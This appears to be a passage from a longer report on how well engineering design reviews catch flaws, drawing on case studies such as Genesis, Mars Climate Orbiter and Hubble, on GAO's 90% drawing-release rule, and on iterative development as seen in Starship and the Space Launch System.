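Engine tests, flight tests and service revealed the remaining flaws. The first three steps, which consist largely of reviews, found 60% of the flaws for 27% of the cost. Pickard and Nolan conclude that reviews detect errors less effectively than tests but are very cost-effective.

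The scores exaggerate the difference. If a requirements error went undetected until a flight test, the method counts it as a miss for requirements validation alone, even though several rounds of testing missed it too. System verification therefore scores 96%, although about 15% of all the flaws were found later.

A fairer measure is the share of the remaining flaws that each step caught. In the same data, design review caught about 28% of the remaining requirements and design flaws. Software verification caught about 30% of all remaining flaws, and system verification about 44%. Some of those flaws could only have appeared in later tests, so these figures slightly understate how well the testers did. But they suggest that a design review at Rolls-Royce found nearly as large a share of the flaws present as the first major round of software tests did, for about half the cost.

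Design review caught only a quarter of the design flaws that the engineers thought it should have been the first to find. Most of what it found were errors in the requirements that the previous step had missed. The data come from one company, and the engineers decided in hindsight where each flaw should have been found.

### Errors that reached spacecraft testing

Some flaws get through reviews and remain when engineers put the system together. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined software errors found during integration and system testing of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

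Lutz found that these dangerous errors arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed to work, or because people misunderstood how the software should interact with the rest of the system. A reviewer who only compares the program with those requirements may miss both kinds of error.

The study provides little evidence of how many errors the reviews had already removed, because it starts with the errors that were left. It provides better evidence of where to look next. The testers caught these errors before they could do harm in flight.

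### Three failures that passed review

Accident reports have the opposite bias from success stories because they describe flaws that every check missed. A flaw caught early rarely becomes famous. If a reviewer had noticed that the sensors in the Genesis capsule faced the wrong way, an engineer would have corrected the drawing and few people outside the project would have heard about it. The reports are therefore good evidence of how reviews fail, but not of how often they fail.

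#### Genesis

The Genesis spacecraft collected particles of the solar wind and sent them back to Earth in a capsule in September 2004. As the capsule slowed in the atmosphere, small weights inside its sensors should have pressed against springs, closed a circuit and started the timer for the parachutes. But the design had the sensors upside down, so the weights could not compress the springs. The capsule hit the Utah desert at 193 miles per hour, though investigators expected scientists to achieve most of the mission's goals with the recovered samples.

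According to NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report*, the technicians installed the sensors as the drawings showed. Lockheed Martin, which built the capsule, had based much of the design on an earlier mission, Stardust. Engineers had tested Stardust's sensors in a centrifuge, which spins a part to imitate deceleration. They planned the same test for Genesis but dropped it, and an engineer compared the drawings with Stardust's instead. The engineer, an electrical specialist without the background to read complex mechanical drawings, missed the error. Nobody filed the change request that should have accompanied the switch from a test to an inspection. Filing one would probably have led someone to question the switch.

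The reviewers saw very little of this. At two management reviews, they read in a single line on a slide that the test had "moved to unit test" and that no separate test was necessary. Managers assumed that the unit test would check which way the sensors faced, but it checked only whether current could flow. The critical design review (CDR) for the capsule's electronics covered 148 pages of charts in four hours, with little technical content.

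A separate "Red Team" also reviewed the project. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, limited the review to three days in June 2000 to avoid delaying the schedule. That fall, one of the team's groups recommended working with the electronics specialists on the parachute trigger. Nobody did so, because the team had no rule requiring its recommendations to be completed.

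According to a later NASA presentation, many engineers also trusted the circuit that fired the parachute charges because they believed it was still the proven design. For this reason, the Red Team's power specialists did not examine it. But the electronics had a new layout, which changed the sensors' direction. NASA recommended reviewing and testing inherited designs as strictly as new ones, and asked for better reviews rather than more of them.

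A reviewer could have found the problem by asking to see the unit test procedure. The centrifuge test would have exposed it even if nobody had asked.

#### Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft as it was about to enter orbit around Mars. Lockheed Martin's ground software calculated the effect of small thruster firings, and JPL's navigators used the results to work out the spacecraft's path. A written specification required the figures in newton-seconds, the metric unit for the total push from a firing, but the software gave them in pound-seconds, which are 4.45 times as large. A push of 44.5 newton-seconds was therefore recorded in the file as 10, which the navigators' program processed as 10 newton-seconds.

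NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how small errors grew over the nine-month flight. The spacecraft had a solar panel on only one side, so pressure from sunlight kept turning it. To compensate, it had to fire its thrusters 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. They aimed to pass 226 kilometers above Mars, but the spacecraft passed at about 57 kilometers, below the 80-kilometer minimum it could survive.

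A reviewer who read the specification for the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software would have found the correct units, because the mistake was in the program. A simple test could have revealed it by comparing the program's output for a known thruster firing with a separate calculation in newton-seconds. NASA found no sign that anyone had run a complete test of this kind, and could not establish whether the software had gone through independent verification and validation (IV&V). The project had not trained its staff well enough to recognize that the software was critical to the mission. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) adds that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the specification properly.

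The navigators who would use the data took over shortly before launch from the team that had handled navigation during development, and had attended neither the preliminary design review (PDR) nor the CDR. There they might have learned about the lopsided solar panel and the frequent firings, and that the spacecraft calculated the effect of each firing itself, in the correct units, and sent the result to Earth. NASA thought that an early comparison with these figures might have exposed the error, but the navigators did not know about them until long after launch.

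For the first four months of the flight, other errors made the files unusable. The navigators started using them in April 1999 and within a week could see that something was wrong. They tried to solve the problem by email and did not file a formal report, so no one outside their group was required to follow it up.

#### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror was the wrong shape when NASA launched the telescope in April 1990. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the mirror using a reflective null corrector, an optical instrument that showed how far the surface was from the intended shape. A lens in the instrument had to be positioned to within a hundredth of a millimeter but was 1.3 millimeters out of place, so the opticians polished the mirror very precisely to the wrong shape.

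NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) describes two other instruments that had shown the error years before launch. One imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror, and the other measured the curvature at the mirror's center. Perkin-Elmer's staff assumed both were faulty and trusted the reflective null corrector. Investigators later checked the one that measured curvature and found it accurate enough to reveal the error.

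The test with the trusted instrument made the mirror look better than the contract required. NASA's reviewers and Perkin-Elmer's own design scientists testified that they had not known about the conflicting results. The division that made the mirror worked without outside technical supervision. Some of its members were concerned about the data, but the people best qualified to interpret it did not examine it in enough detail.

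Measuring the trusted instrument again would have revealed the misplaced lens, and its designers had provided access for this purpose. Testing the whole telescope at full accuracy would have required extra mirrors at least as large as Hubble's own, at about the cost of the telescope's entire optical assembly. A cruder test would have been enough to find an error this large. Some simple tests were considered but rejected, at a time when costs had increased several-fold and the program faced cancellation. Eastman Kodak made a backup mirror and checked it with two instruments of different designs, and the investigators had every reason to believe that its shape was correct.

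Perkin-Elmer already had the independent evidence that a second team is supposed to provide, but failed to use it because the people relying on one instrument were free to decide that the other two were wrong. A disagreement between checks needs the same treatment as a reviewer's request for action, with a named person to explain it and someone else to accept the explanation.

### Six classes of flaw

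These failures and the studies of software suggest that reviews are much better at finding some flaws than others.

| Class | Example from the thrusters | How well reviews handle it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or ambiguous requirement | Nothing covers a command to fire while a valve is closing | Fairly well, if reviewers read the requirements early | Moderate |
| Local mistake | The program compares a burn time with the wrong number | Well | Strong for software |
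| Interface mismatch | One program sends seconds and another expects milliseconds | Poorly, unless people compare both sides | Moderate |
| Reused part in new conditions | A 30-second timer from an old mission cuts off a 45-second burn | Poorly, if reviewers trust the old design | Weak: mainly individual cases |
| Wrong shared assumption | Everyone thinks cold valves close as fast as warm ones | Poorly | Strong for software, weaker for hardware |
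| Behavior that appears only in operation | Years of use wear a valve in a way nobody predicted | Very poorly | Moderate |

The evidence on local mistakes is strongest because researchers have run controlled experiments in which they knew where the faults were. But the experiments mostly used small programs and documents, and reviewers who can find a wrong number in ten pages may miss it in 148 pages of charts.

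Reviews catch many requirements errors but miss others. In 203 inspections at JPL, teams found a higher density of defects in requirements documents than in later work, and requirements errors became much less common at Goddard when it had a separate team check for them. At Rolls-Royce, however, about 40% of requirements errors got past the step that should have caught them. Missing requirements are harder to notice than conflicting ones because the reviewer has to know what the system needs, not just read the document.

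Interface mismatches are easy to see once someone compares both sides of the interface. Reviews can miss them because each team reviews its own part, and the specification may look correct, as it did for Mars Climate Orbiter. Exchanging real data between the two programs is a better check than rereading the specification. Boeing also missed Starliner's timer fault in 2019, when it had not run a realistic simulation of the whole flight.

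These classes of flaw overlap. The upside-down sensors on Genesis were a local mistake, the kind reviewers usually catch, but they missed this one because they believed the design was proven. Calling a part "reused" can therefore make other kinds of flaw harder to find. A reviewer can counter this by asking what has changed since the part last worked, including its position, its surroundings and how people will use it.

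Wrong assumptions that people share are harder to deal with because adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. Experiments on separately written programs showed this for software. For hardware, the evidence comes mostly from cases like Hubble, where an outside measurement contradicted what people believed.

Reviewers can't check a design against conditions that nobody knows about yet. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that engineers continue to discover requirements for a spacecraft's software after it is in use. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, they studied software changes made on seven spacecraft after problems in flight. The original requirements had rarely been wrong. Engineers mostly added new ones to handle rare events or compensate for failing hardware. The study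 was small, but it gives projects a reason to monitor a spacecraft closely after launch and to keep the ability to change its software. At a design review, the board can ask whether the operators would notice a valve closing more slowly each month, and what they could do about it.

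## Whether a finished design at critical design review predicts cost and delay

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measures how complete a design is at critical design review (CDR) by the share of drawings that engineers have released to manufacturing. It wants at least 90% released by then. Engineers release a drawing when it is final, so that the factory can order material and make tools from it.

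The rule is based on the idea that changes cost less on paper than after manufacture. Auditors also like the measure because they can count drawings without judging the design.

### The five programs behind the rule

GAO's *Best Practices* (2002) made the case for the 90% rule. GAO visited five companies, including Caterpillar, Xerox and General Electric's jet engine business, and concluded that successful companies finish about 90% of their drawings before they pay for initial manufacturing. GAO then looked at five Pentagon programs.

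| Program | Drawings complete by CDR | Later rise in unit cost | Delay to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-9X, an air-to-air missile | 95% | 4% | 1 month |
| F/A-18E/F, a Navy fighter | 56% | None | 3 months |
| F-22, an Air Force fighter | 26% | 23% | 18 months |
| PAC-3, a missile that intercepts other missiles | 21% | 159% | 39 months |
| ATIRCM/CMWS, a missile defense system for aircraft | 21% | 182% | 34 months |

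The F-22 shows how unfinished drawings can cause trouble. The Air Force declared the design stable in 1995 with about a quarter of the drawings done, and the program did not reach 90% until 1998. Meanwhile, large sections of the first aircraft arrived at final assembly incomplete, so workers had to build them out of order. An independent team found in 1997 that the first three aircraft were taking far more labor than planned. By the end of 2001, the estimated development cost had risen 34% since the critical design review.

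The managers of ATIRCM/CMWS went ahead in 1997 even though they knew a critical component needed a major redesign. GAO blames such decisions on the Pentagon's incentives. A manager who finds a serious problem early may lose the next year's funding, so finding it later can be safer.

However, the five programs are weak evidence for a 90% threshold. GAO chose them because they had turned out well or badly, and both successes were upgrades of existing weapons. The F/A-18E/F missed the threshold by a wide margin and still met its cost target. GAO's explanation is that the program had finished over 90% of its higher-level drawings, which show how the main parts fit together. That is plausible, but GAO could have found a similar explanation for any program that did well. The three programs that turned out badly had finished nearly equal percentages of their drawings, yet their unit costs rose by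 between 23% and 182%. GAO also did not obtain the companies' cost and schedule results, which the companies considered sensitive, so it could not compare them with the Pentagon's.

### Three years of statistical tests

GAO first tested its advice statistically in 2018, on 15 weapon programs that had passed a CDR and started production. As GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2018) explains, it examined eight recommended practices and found significantly less cost growth and delay among programs that had followed one or more of these three:

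- bringing critical technologies close to their final form before starting development
- holding a preliminary design review (PDR) before starting development
- releasing 90% of drawings by CDR

GAO used a means test, which compares the average results of programs that did and didn't follow a practice. At 95% confidence, a difference counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (Durbin and Walker, 2018), a set of slides by two GAO staff members, gives the difference in cost growth as 56 to 63 percentage points. That range covers all three practices, so it doesn't measure the effect of finished drawings alone.

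A year later GAO repeated the test with 17 programs and a looser standard of 90% confidence, and it did not replicate the drawings result. GAO reports this in the full text of its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2019, but the online summary still lists drawings among the three practices linked to better results "over the past two years".

GAO found the same result in 2020 when it tested 21 programs for its *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment*. Programs that had released 90% of their drawings by CDR also had less schedule growth, 10% compared with 50% for the others. The table gives the average change in cost with and without each practice.

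| Year | Programs | 90% of drawings by CDR | PDR before development | Technology close to final form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| 2019 | 17 | Not confirmed | −0.5% with, +65.6% without | −5.4% with, +24.0% without |
| 2020 | 21 | −5.5% with, +45.1% without | −13.1% with, +33.6% without | Not significant |

Holding the preliminary design review before committing to development was the only practice that passed in all three years. If GAO had to pick one practice on this evidence, it would be that one rather than finishing the drawings by the critical design review.

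The 2020 figures are also for unit cost, which includes each weapon's share of the development cost. If the Pentagon buys half as many missiles as planned, the unit cost rises even if the engineers made no mistakes.

### How far a small sample can mislead

With so few programs, one very large overrun can dominate an average. If seven of a group's eight programs overrun their budgets by 10% and the eighth overruns by 400%, the group's average overrun is about 59%, compared with 10% if the eighth had matched the others. That one program creates a gap of about 49 percentage points, nearly as large as the one GAO reported in 2018.

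A test comparing the groups' means offers some protection against an outlier, because the outlier also makes the results in its group much more spread out. In this example, if the programs in the other group all overrun by about 10%, the gap is only about one standard error, and the test would require roughly two. An outlier can therefore exaggerate a gap that several other programs also support, but it would rarely be enough on its own to produce a significant result. It can also hide a real difference, which is one possible reason the drawings result vanished in 2019. GAO warns that the small sample and the peculiarities of each program limit its analysis.

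Testing many practices can also produce false positives. At 90% confidence, a practice that makes no difference has a one in ten chance of appearing significant. If GAO tests eight such practices, it should expect about one false positive for cost and another for schedule. A false positive for drawings in two years out of three is less likely, but most of the programs probably appeared in more than one year's test, so the three results are not independent.

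### Easier programs finish their drawings sooner

Even if chance cannot explain a gap, finished drawings may contribute little to it. For example, an upgrade of an existing missile starts with most of its drawings done, so it may meet the 90% rule easily, but it may stay on budget because its engineers already know how to build it.

In an invented set of 20 programs, every upgrade overruns by 5% and every new design by 60%, whether or not the engineers finish their drawings.

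| | 90% of drawings by CDR | Less than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 8 | 2 |
| New designs | 2 | 8 |
| Average overrun | 16% | 49% |

The programs that met the rule appear to do better by 33 percentage points, even though finishing the drawings saved no money. GAO's comparison of averages would give the same result. To tell whether the difference comes from finished drawings or from the type of program, GAO would need to compare upgrades with upgrades and new designs with new designs, which is difficult with 21 programs.

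Late drawings can also be a symptom of another problem that is delaying the project. If a supplier hasn't settled the size of a pump, engineers can't finish the drawing of the compartment around it, and the late pump will itself delay the project. Ordering the engineers to release the drawing would raise the percentage of drawings released, but the pump wouldn't arrive any sooner.

### An academic study of the same question

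Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, tested GAO's advice on weapons in development. Programs that followed the drawings rule had less cost growth and less delay. Those that followed GAO's advice on mature technology had less delay but no less cost growth. In a dissertation with the same title, Katz also found little evidence of any benefit from the Pentagon's own guidance on maturity.

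This supports the drawings rule more firmly than GAO's changing results do. Katz and colleagues write that following the rule "can lead to" lower cost growth, but a comparison of past programs can't show that the rule is the cause, since easier programs may again have finished their drawings sooner.

Their result on technology also differs from their earlier one. Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012), in *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, presented a preliminary analysis of 32 weapon systems, chosen at random from 54 with enough data in GAO's reports. They found that systems with less mature technology at the start had more delay and more cost growth. They left the analysis of drawings for later work.

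The 2012 analysis is weak evidence of how well technology maturity predicts the cost of a particular weapon. Maturity accounted for 99% of the variation in cost growth up to the design review and 84% up to the start of production. But the researchers had grouped the systems by maturity before fitting a curve, and averaging within groups removes most of the differences between individual programs. GAO's own tests have also been inconsistent, linking mature technology to lower costs in 2019 but not in 2020. Technology maturity's link to delay has more support than its link to cost.

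### What happened at NASA

GAO has applied the same 90% threshold to NASA's major projects, those that cost more than $250 million. In 2011, GAO's *Additional Cost Transparency and Design Criteria Needed for National Aeronautics and Space* reported that NASA's engineering handbook repeated this threshold, but the agency's acquisition policy set no measure of a stable design.

GAO's *NASA* (2020) reports that in 2010 none of nine projects had met the threshold, and that on average they had released 31% of their drawings by CDR. The average had risen to 73% by 2013 and was 73% again in 2020, when four of 12 projects met the threshold.

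Between 2017 and 2020, the average share of drawings released rose from 66% to 73%, yet cost growth across NASA's major projects worsened each year, reaching about 31%. This doesn't support the rule, but it doesn't refute it either, because a few very expensive projects can drive the total.

GAO also tracks how many drawings projects add after CDR. In 2020, nine of the 12 projects had added some. The average increase was about 18%, and the largest was 70%. The four projects with the largest increases, which included the James Webb Space Telescope and the Orion crew capsule, had all missed the 90% threshold. This is weak evidence of a link, because eight of the 12 projects had missed the threshold, and four projects picked at random would all come from those eight about 14% of the time.

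This comparison is also flawed because drawings added after the review can lower a project's score. Suppose a project expects to need 1,000 drawings and has released 920 at CDR, or 92%. If it then runs into trouble and needs another 180, those 920 drawings are only 78% of the total, and the project fails a test it passed at the review. This happened to the Landsat 9 satellite, which met the threshold in GAO's 2019 assessment but not in the one for 2020. GAO's 2002 percentages for the AIM-9X and F-22 likewise used the number of drawings each program eventually needed. Because such a score falls when a design runs into trouble, it will match bad outcomes better than the percentage reviewers had at CDR.

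NASA's Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, an experimental supersonic aircraft, is a good reason to take a low score seriously. Its managers aimed for 60% to 70% rather than 90% because the contractor was making parts as it finished the main drawings. They reached 37%, partly because the contractor had too few experienced stress analysts and suppliers were late with specifications. In 2020 they told GAO they were confident in their approach. The aircraft first flew in October 2025, more than three and a half years after the original date. The missing drawings may not have caused the delay, but the staffing and supplier problems behind them were already visible at CDR.

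### Costs that no drawing could predict

GAO's latest review of the agency, *NASA* (2026), appeared in July. Of 18 projects in development, two reported new delays, totaling two months, and three reported new cost overruns, totaling $501 million. The accumulated overrun was nearly $4.7 billion, of which the Orion spacecraft alone accounted for about $3.5 billion.

Some causes of cost growth and delay were unrelated to the state of a design. A radar satellite built with India launched late because an Indian rocket had failed on another mission and engineers had to make sure the same fault would not recur. NASA lost almost 22% of its civil servants in 2025, and 25 of its 36 major projects reported effects from the loss. NASA also stopped work on several lunar projects, partly because it changed its plans for returning to the Moon.

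Missing the threshold is also a poor guide to which projects will fail. According to GAO, 30 of 53 major NASA projects since 2009 (57%) kept development cost growth below 15%, although most projects in each year's assessment had missed the 90% threshold. If about two thirds of the 53, or 35 projects, missed it, at least 12 of those must still have avoided a large overrun, because only 23 projects had cost growth of 15% or more.

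### What drawings leave out

NASA no longer uses the 90% drawing rule internally. It told GAO that the rule predates computerized drawings and doesn't suit modern projects. Some of its managers look instead at how much spare mass and power a spacecraft has, or how fast its requirements are growing, but they have not agreed on a replacement. GAO kept the rule in 2020 because it could apply it to most projects and because an expert panel had listed it among several useful measures in 2013. In its next assessment, GAO still called drawings a useful indicator, but it was already looking for updated practices and has since adopted newer criteria.

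Software is the most obvious omission when released drawings are used to measure how complete a design is. A program can release every drawing of a computer and its cables before anyone has finished the code. Complete valve drawings would not show, for example, that the thruster software checks only every 100 milliseconds whether to end a burn, which would make the spacecraft miss its target. In a survey for GAO's 2020 *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment*, 26 of 42 weapon programs reported that software had been a risk, and 11 reported that software problems or changes had raised their total costs.

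A released drawing can also be wrong. The drawings for the Genesis capsule showed its sensors upside down, and technicians installed them that way. The percentage of drawings released measures how much of the design is finished, but reviewers still have to check whether the design works.

### How a review board can use the percentage

The evidence supports treating a low percentage at CDR as a warning sign. The programs with very few drawings in 2002 did badly, GAO found a link in two of its three statistical tests, and Katz and colleagues also found one. This research doesn't show that 90% is better than 80%, or that rushing out the last drawings to reach the threshold saves money. A manager who needs a good score could also release drawings that aren't ready and revise them later.

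A board learns more from the percentage of completed drawings if it asks which drawings are missing and why. The F/A-18E/F lacked almost half of its drawings but had most of those that showed how its parts fit together. A project that lacks only the drawings for its cable clamps is in better shape than one that has 95% of its drawings but is still redesigning its engine. The board could also ask how many drawings the project estimated at PDR that it would need. If that total has since grown from 1,000 to 1,300, the design is still changing, whatever percentage is complete.

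Proving that finished drawings reduce costs would require better records. Auditors would have to record the percentage of drawings each project had finished on the day of its critical design review, without revising it later, and note how much of the design was new. They would then have to compare projects of similar difficulty as their costs came in.

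## Reviewing a design in advance or building and testing it

Counting finished drawings makes sense for a project that completes its design before building anything. In iterative development, a team builds, tests and changes a product in repeated short cycles, so a large part of the design doesn't exist until tests show what works. Since 2022, GAO has urged the Pentagon to work this way, and it now judges weapon programs partly by whether they do.

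### How companies develop products in cycles

GAO's *Iterative Cycles Enable Rapid Delivery of Complex, Innovative Products* (2023) describes the methods of 14 successful companies, including SpaceX, Volvo and Microsoft. The companies start with a broad need and work out detailed requirements as they go. For the spacecraft's thrusters, the need might be to keep the telescope steady. Engineers would simulate a valve, build a prototype, measure how fast it closes, and calculate how far the telescope would swing. If it swung too far, they would change the valve and try again. They would set the required closing time from these trials, whereas a conventional project would write a requirement of 50 milliseconds into the baseline before anyone had built a valve.

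The first goal is a minimum viable product, a version with just enough features for customers to find it useful. If a feature isn't ready, the team postpones it to a later version. Once users are satisfied with a prototype, the team stops changing the hardware and prepares to manufacture it, but can still add functions through software updates.

Engineers do much of the early testing on computers. A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep updating with data from the physical product. Danfoss, which makes industrial equipment, told GAO that it could test 500 designs with a digital twin in the time it once took to test five. But a simulation can be wrong, so the chipmaker NVIDIA trains its engineers not to trust one until its results match those of physical tests. Companies also test the whole product, because parts that work separately can fail together. Microsoft found problems with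 the hinge of its Surface Duo only when it dropped the assembled device.

These companies still have gates. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), they reconsider the case for each product at least every six months and hold back most of the money until tests have validated the design. Volvo used to commit a project's full budget at fixed gates, which made it slow and "painful" to end a project that was no longer worth finishing. Managers now decide more often whether to continue a project, using test results as well as plans.

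Danfoss told GAO that in 2021 it needed less than 20 months on average to bring a product to market, compared with over 35 months four years earlier. These are the company's own figures, and other changes may have contributed to the improvement. GAO also chose the 14 companies because they were successful, so its study can't show how many others used the same methods and failed. Most of the companies sell software, electronics or vehicles, which are much easier to test repeatedly than a warship.

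### Why GAO changed its criteria

Under its older criteria, GAO assessed what a program knew at fixed points, such as whether its technology was mature when development began and whether it had released 90% of its drawings by critical design review (CDR). GAO explains in slides that these criteria suited products made mostly of hardware and developed in a fixed sequence, where the main concerns were cost and capability. The new criteria are for products that combine hardware and software, and put more weight on speed.

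There are two reasons for the change. Software can now alter what a weapon does after delivery, so a complete set of drawings describes less of the product than it once did. Also, a program that fixes its requirements at the start may spend ten years meeting them and then deliver a weapon that no longer suits the threat.

The new criteria keep the old requirement that a product's technology be mature enough before development begins. The companies in GAO's study wait until they are confident of this, and they postpone anything that threatens the schedule. A team that knows how to make valves can go through many versions of one in a few months, but nobody can say how many cycles it will need if it first has to invent a metal that survives the fuel.

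### Fast programs that were not fast

In 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's major weapon programs were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even an initial capability, 18 months longer than the year before. GAO's July 2026 assessment put the average at just over 12 years. That average excludes six programs that have not set a new delivery date, most because of long delays, so the true average is probably higher.

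The Pentagon already has a rapid pathway, which is meant to produce a prototype or start fielding a weapon within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered it with immature technology. For most weapons, GAO considers a technology mature once a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. GAO looked at seven programs that had started with immature technology and since left the pathway, and found that none were ready for production or use when they left. A program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines has also left the pathway, and now plans to provide its first capability 14 years after it began. The Army did not identify the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle until seven years after it put the vehicle on the pathway.

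For contrast, GAO points to the F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology and reached full production within five years. The comparison is a little unfair because the F-15EX updates an aircraft that first flew in 1972. But GAO is right in its main conclusion that a faster procedure has not made programs fast when they still had to develop the technology they needed. GAO recommended that the Pentagon either require mature technology at the start of the pathway or develop immature technology separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

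These results provide little evidence about iterative development itself, since few weapon programs have tried it. Of the 48 programs that GAO examined, only 16 had or planned a minimum viable product that met GAO's criteria, and four were developing or planning a full digital twin. Forty-five collected user feedback or planned to, but only 13 had or planned formal agreements to keep users involved.

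GAO blames the fixed sequence for some expensive failures. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a ground system for controlling GPS satellites, and canceled it in April 2026. GAO had warned in 2019 that the program was not acting on users' feedback. But when most programs follow a fixed sequence, most failed programs will have followed one too, so such cases can't show that iterative development would have done better.

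Some rapid programs have also cut tests to save time. The Air Force reduced the planned test flights of a hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five, and officials still told GAO that the schedule had "effectively zero margin", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. Cutting tests to meet a deadline defeats the purpose of iterative development, which depends on what engineers learn from tests.

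### The reforms of November 2025

On November 7, 2025, the defense secretary issued two memos that changed how the Pentagon buys weapons. One made fast delivery the priority. The other abolished the central system for setting weapon requirements and ordered each military service to review its own requirements process.

A strategy published the same month calls for managing related weapons as a group so that money can move between them. It also calls for using feedback from troops to judge whether a product meets their needs. Congress then created executive positions to run these groups. The executives must use iterative development and can change or end individual programs.

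The strategy also calls for plans to mature the technology of programs on the rapid pathway, which addresses the weakness GAO found. In June 2026 GAO said it was too soon to see results. Weapons take so long to develop that it could be years before even a successful reform shortens delivery times.

### Starship and the Space Launch System

SpaceX is the best-known example of building and testing in spaceflight. It first launched its complete Starship rocket in April 2023, and the rocket broke up about four minutes after liftoff. The exhaust tore apart the concrete under the launch mount. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said that SpaceX had been making a water-cooled steel plate to protect the ground, but the plate wasn't ready in time and the company had wrongly expected the concrete to survive one launch.

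SpaceX lost more vehicles over the next three years, including the upper stage on two flights in a row in early 2025. Starship first reached orbit on its 14th flight, on September 28, 2026, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). On the 15th flight, in November, the upper stage released 26 satellites and returned after about 22.5 hours, and mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it for the first time. The arms had caught boosters on earlier flights, but this time the booster came down at sea and exploded, according to Barker's *SpaceX Starship blasts off from Texas as Super Heavy rocket explodes* (2026).

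NASA's Space Launch System went through the agency's full series of reviews. Congress ordered the rocket in 2010 and wanted it ready by the end of 2016. It first flew in November 2022 and sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon. The reviews had not caught a problem with Orion's heat shield, which lost charred material in a way that engineers had not predicted. NASA took about two years to explain the loss.

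| | Starship | Space Launch System |
|---|---|---|
| Start | SpaceX presented an early design in 2016 | Congress ordered it in 2010 |
| First flight of the whole rocket | April 2023, failed | November 2022, succeeded |
| First flight to reach orbit | 14th, about ten years after the start | First, about 12 years after the start |
| Spending | More than $15 billion by the company's 2026 stock market filing | About $23.8 billion through 2022 |
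| Reuse | Tower has caught boosters and one upper stage | None |

The Starship spending figure comes from Roulette and Wang's report on the filing. The NASA figure comes from the agency's inspector general and leaves out the Orion capsule.

Starship cost less and took slightly less time to reach orbit, but the table doesn't show that its method was better. On several earlier flights, SpaceX deliberately stopped just short of orbit so that the upper stage would come down even if its engines failed to restart. The count of 14 flights therefore makes Starship look less successful than it was. But NASA's rocket had already sent a capsule around the Moon, while Starship has not yet left Earth orbit.

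The two programs differ in much more than their method. SpaceX wanted a fully reusable rocket with new engines, which is a harder goal. NASA started with engines and boosters from the space shuttle, partly because Congress wanted it to use existing contracts and skills, and still finished six years late. SpaceX could decide how much to spend and how many rockets to lose, while NASA depended on yearly budgets from Congress. Each of NASA's rockets costs more than $2 billion to build, and the agency planned to put astronauts on the second one. It could not have afforded to lose several while learning to fly them.

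### When a review pays for itself

The cost of failure explains much of this difference, and a simple rule makes the comparison explicit. A review in advance is worth its cost if that cost is less than:

p·d·L

Here p is the chance that the design has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the review finds the flaw and the project fixes it, and L is the extra loss if a test or actual use reveals it instead. The cost of the review includes any delay it causes.

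The table applies the rule to two invented cases, a cheap prototype rocket with no crew and a nuclear reactor.

| | Prototype | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flaw (p) | 30% | 1% |
| Chance that review finds it (d) | 50% | 50% |
| Extra loss otherwise (L) | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Expected saving (p·d·L) | $1.5 million | $50 million |
| Cost of a full review | $3 million | $10 million |
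| Does the review pay? | No | Yes |

The reactor is much less likely than the prototype to have a flaw, but a flaw would cost a thousand times as much. The review would still pay for itself if the chance of a flaw were only 0.3%. For the prototype, a full review costs twice what it is expected to save, but a smaller check could still pay for itself. For example, if two engineers spent $100,000 worth of time on it and had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the expected saving would be $300,000.

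Delay can be the largest cost of a review. SpaceX spent $3 billion on developing Starship in 2025, or about $8 million a day. A review that stopped all work for a month would cost about $250 million. With the prototype's values for p and d, such a review would be worthwhile only if a flaw could cost more than about $1.7 billion. In practice most people would carry on with other work during the review, so the real cost would be far lower. But the calculation shows why a company with another rocket almost ready may prefer to launch.

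The rule can also give the wrong answer if L covers only the next test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the test flight doesn't reveal the prototype's flaw and the flaw later destroys a version carrying a crew, at a loss of $2 billion. The average loss is then 95% of $10 million plus 5% of $2 billion, or about $110 million. The expected saving rises to about $16 million, so the full review is worth its $3 million. A team that plans to put people on its rocket therefore has reason to review some parts of even a cheap prototype, especially those whose faults a test flight might not reveal.

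Nobody knows p and d precisely, and no formula can settle how much a life is worth. The rule is still useful because people who apply it have to state what they disagree about. An engineer who thinks a review is a waste of time may believe that the design is sound, that reviewers wouldn't spot the flaw, or that a failure would do little harm. Past reviews can give some evidence about the second point. If the likely flaw is an assumption that everyone shares, d may be close to zero, and the money would be better spent on a test.

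### Building products before the design is settled

Concurrency means producing something while its design or testing is still unfinished. Iterative development also involves building hardware early, but in smaller quantities. A team that makes five prototype valves and finds a fault has five valves to replace. If the factory has already put valves in 200 spacecraft, the same fault means 200 repairs, so L grows with every unit produced.

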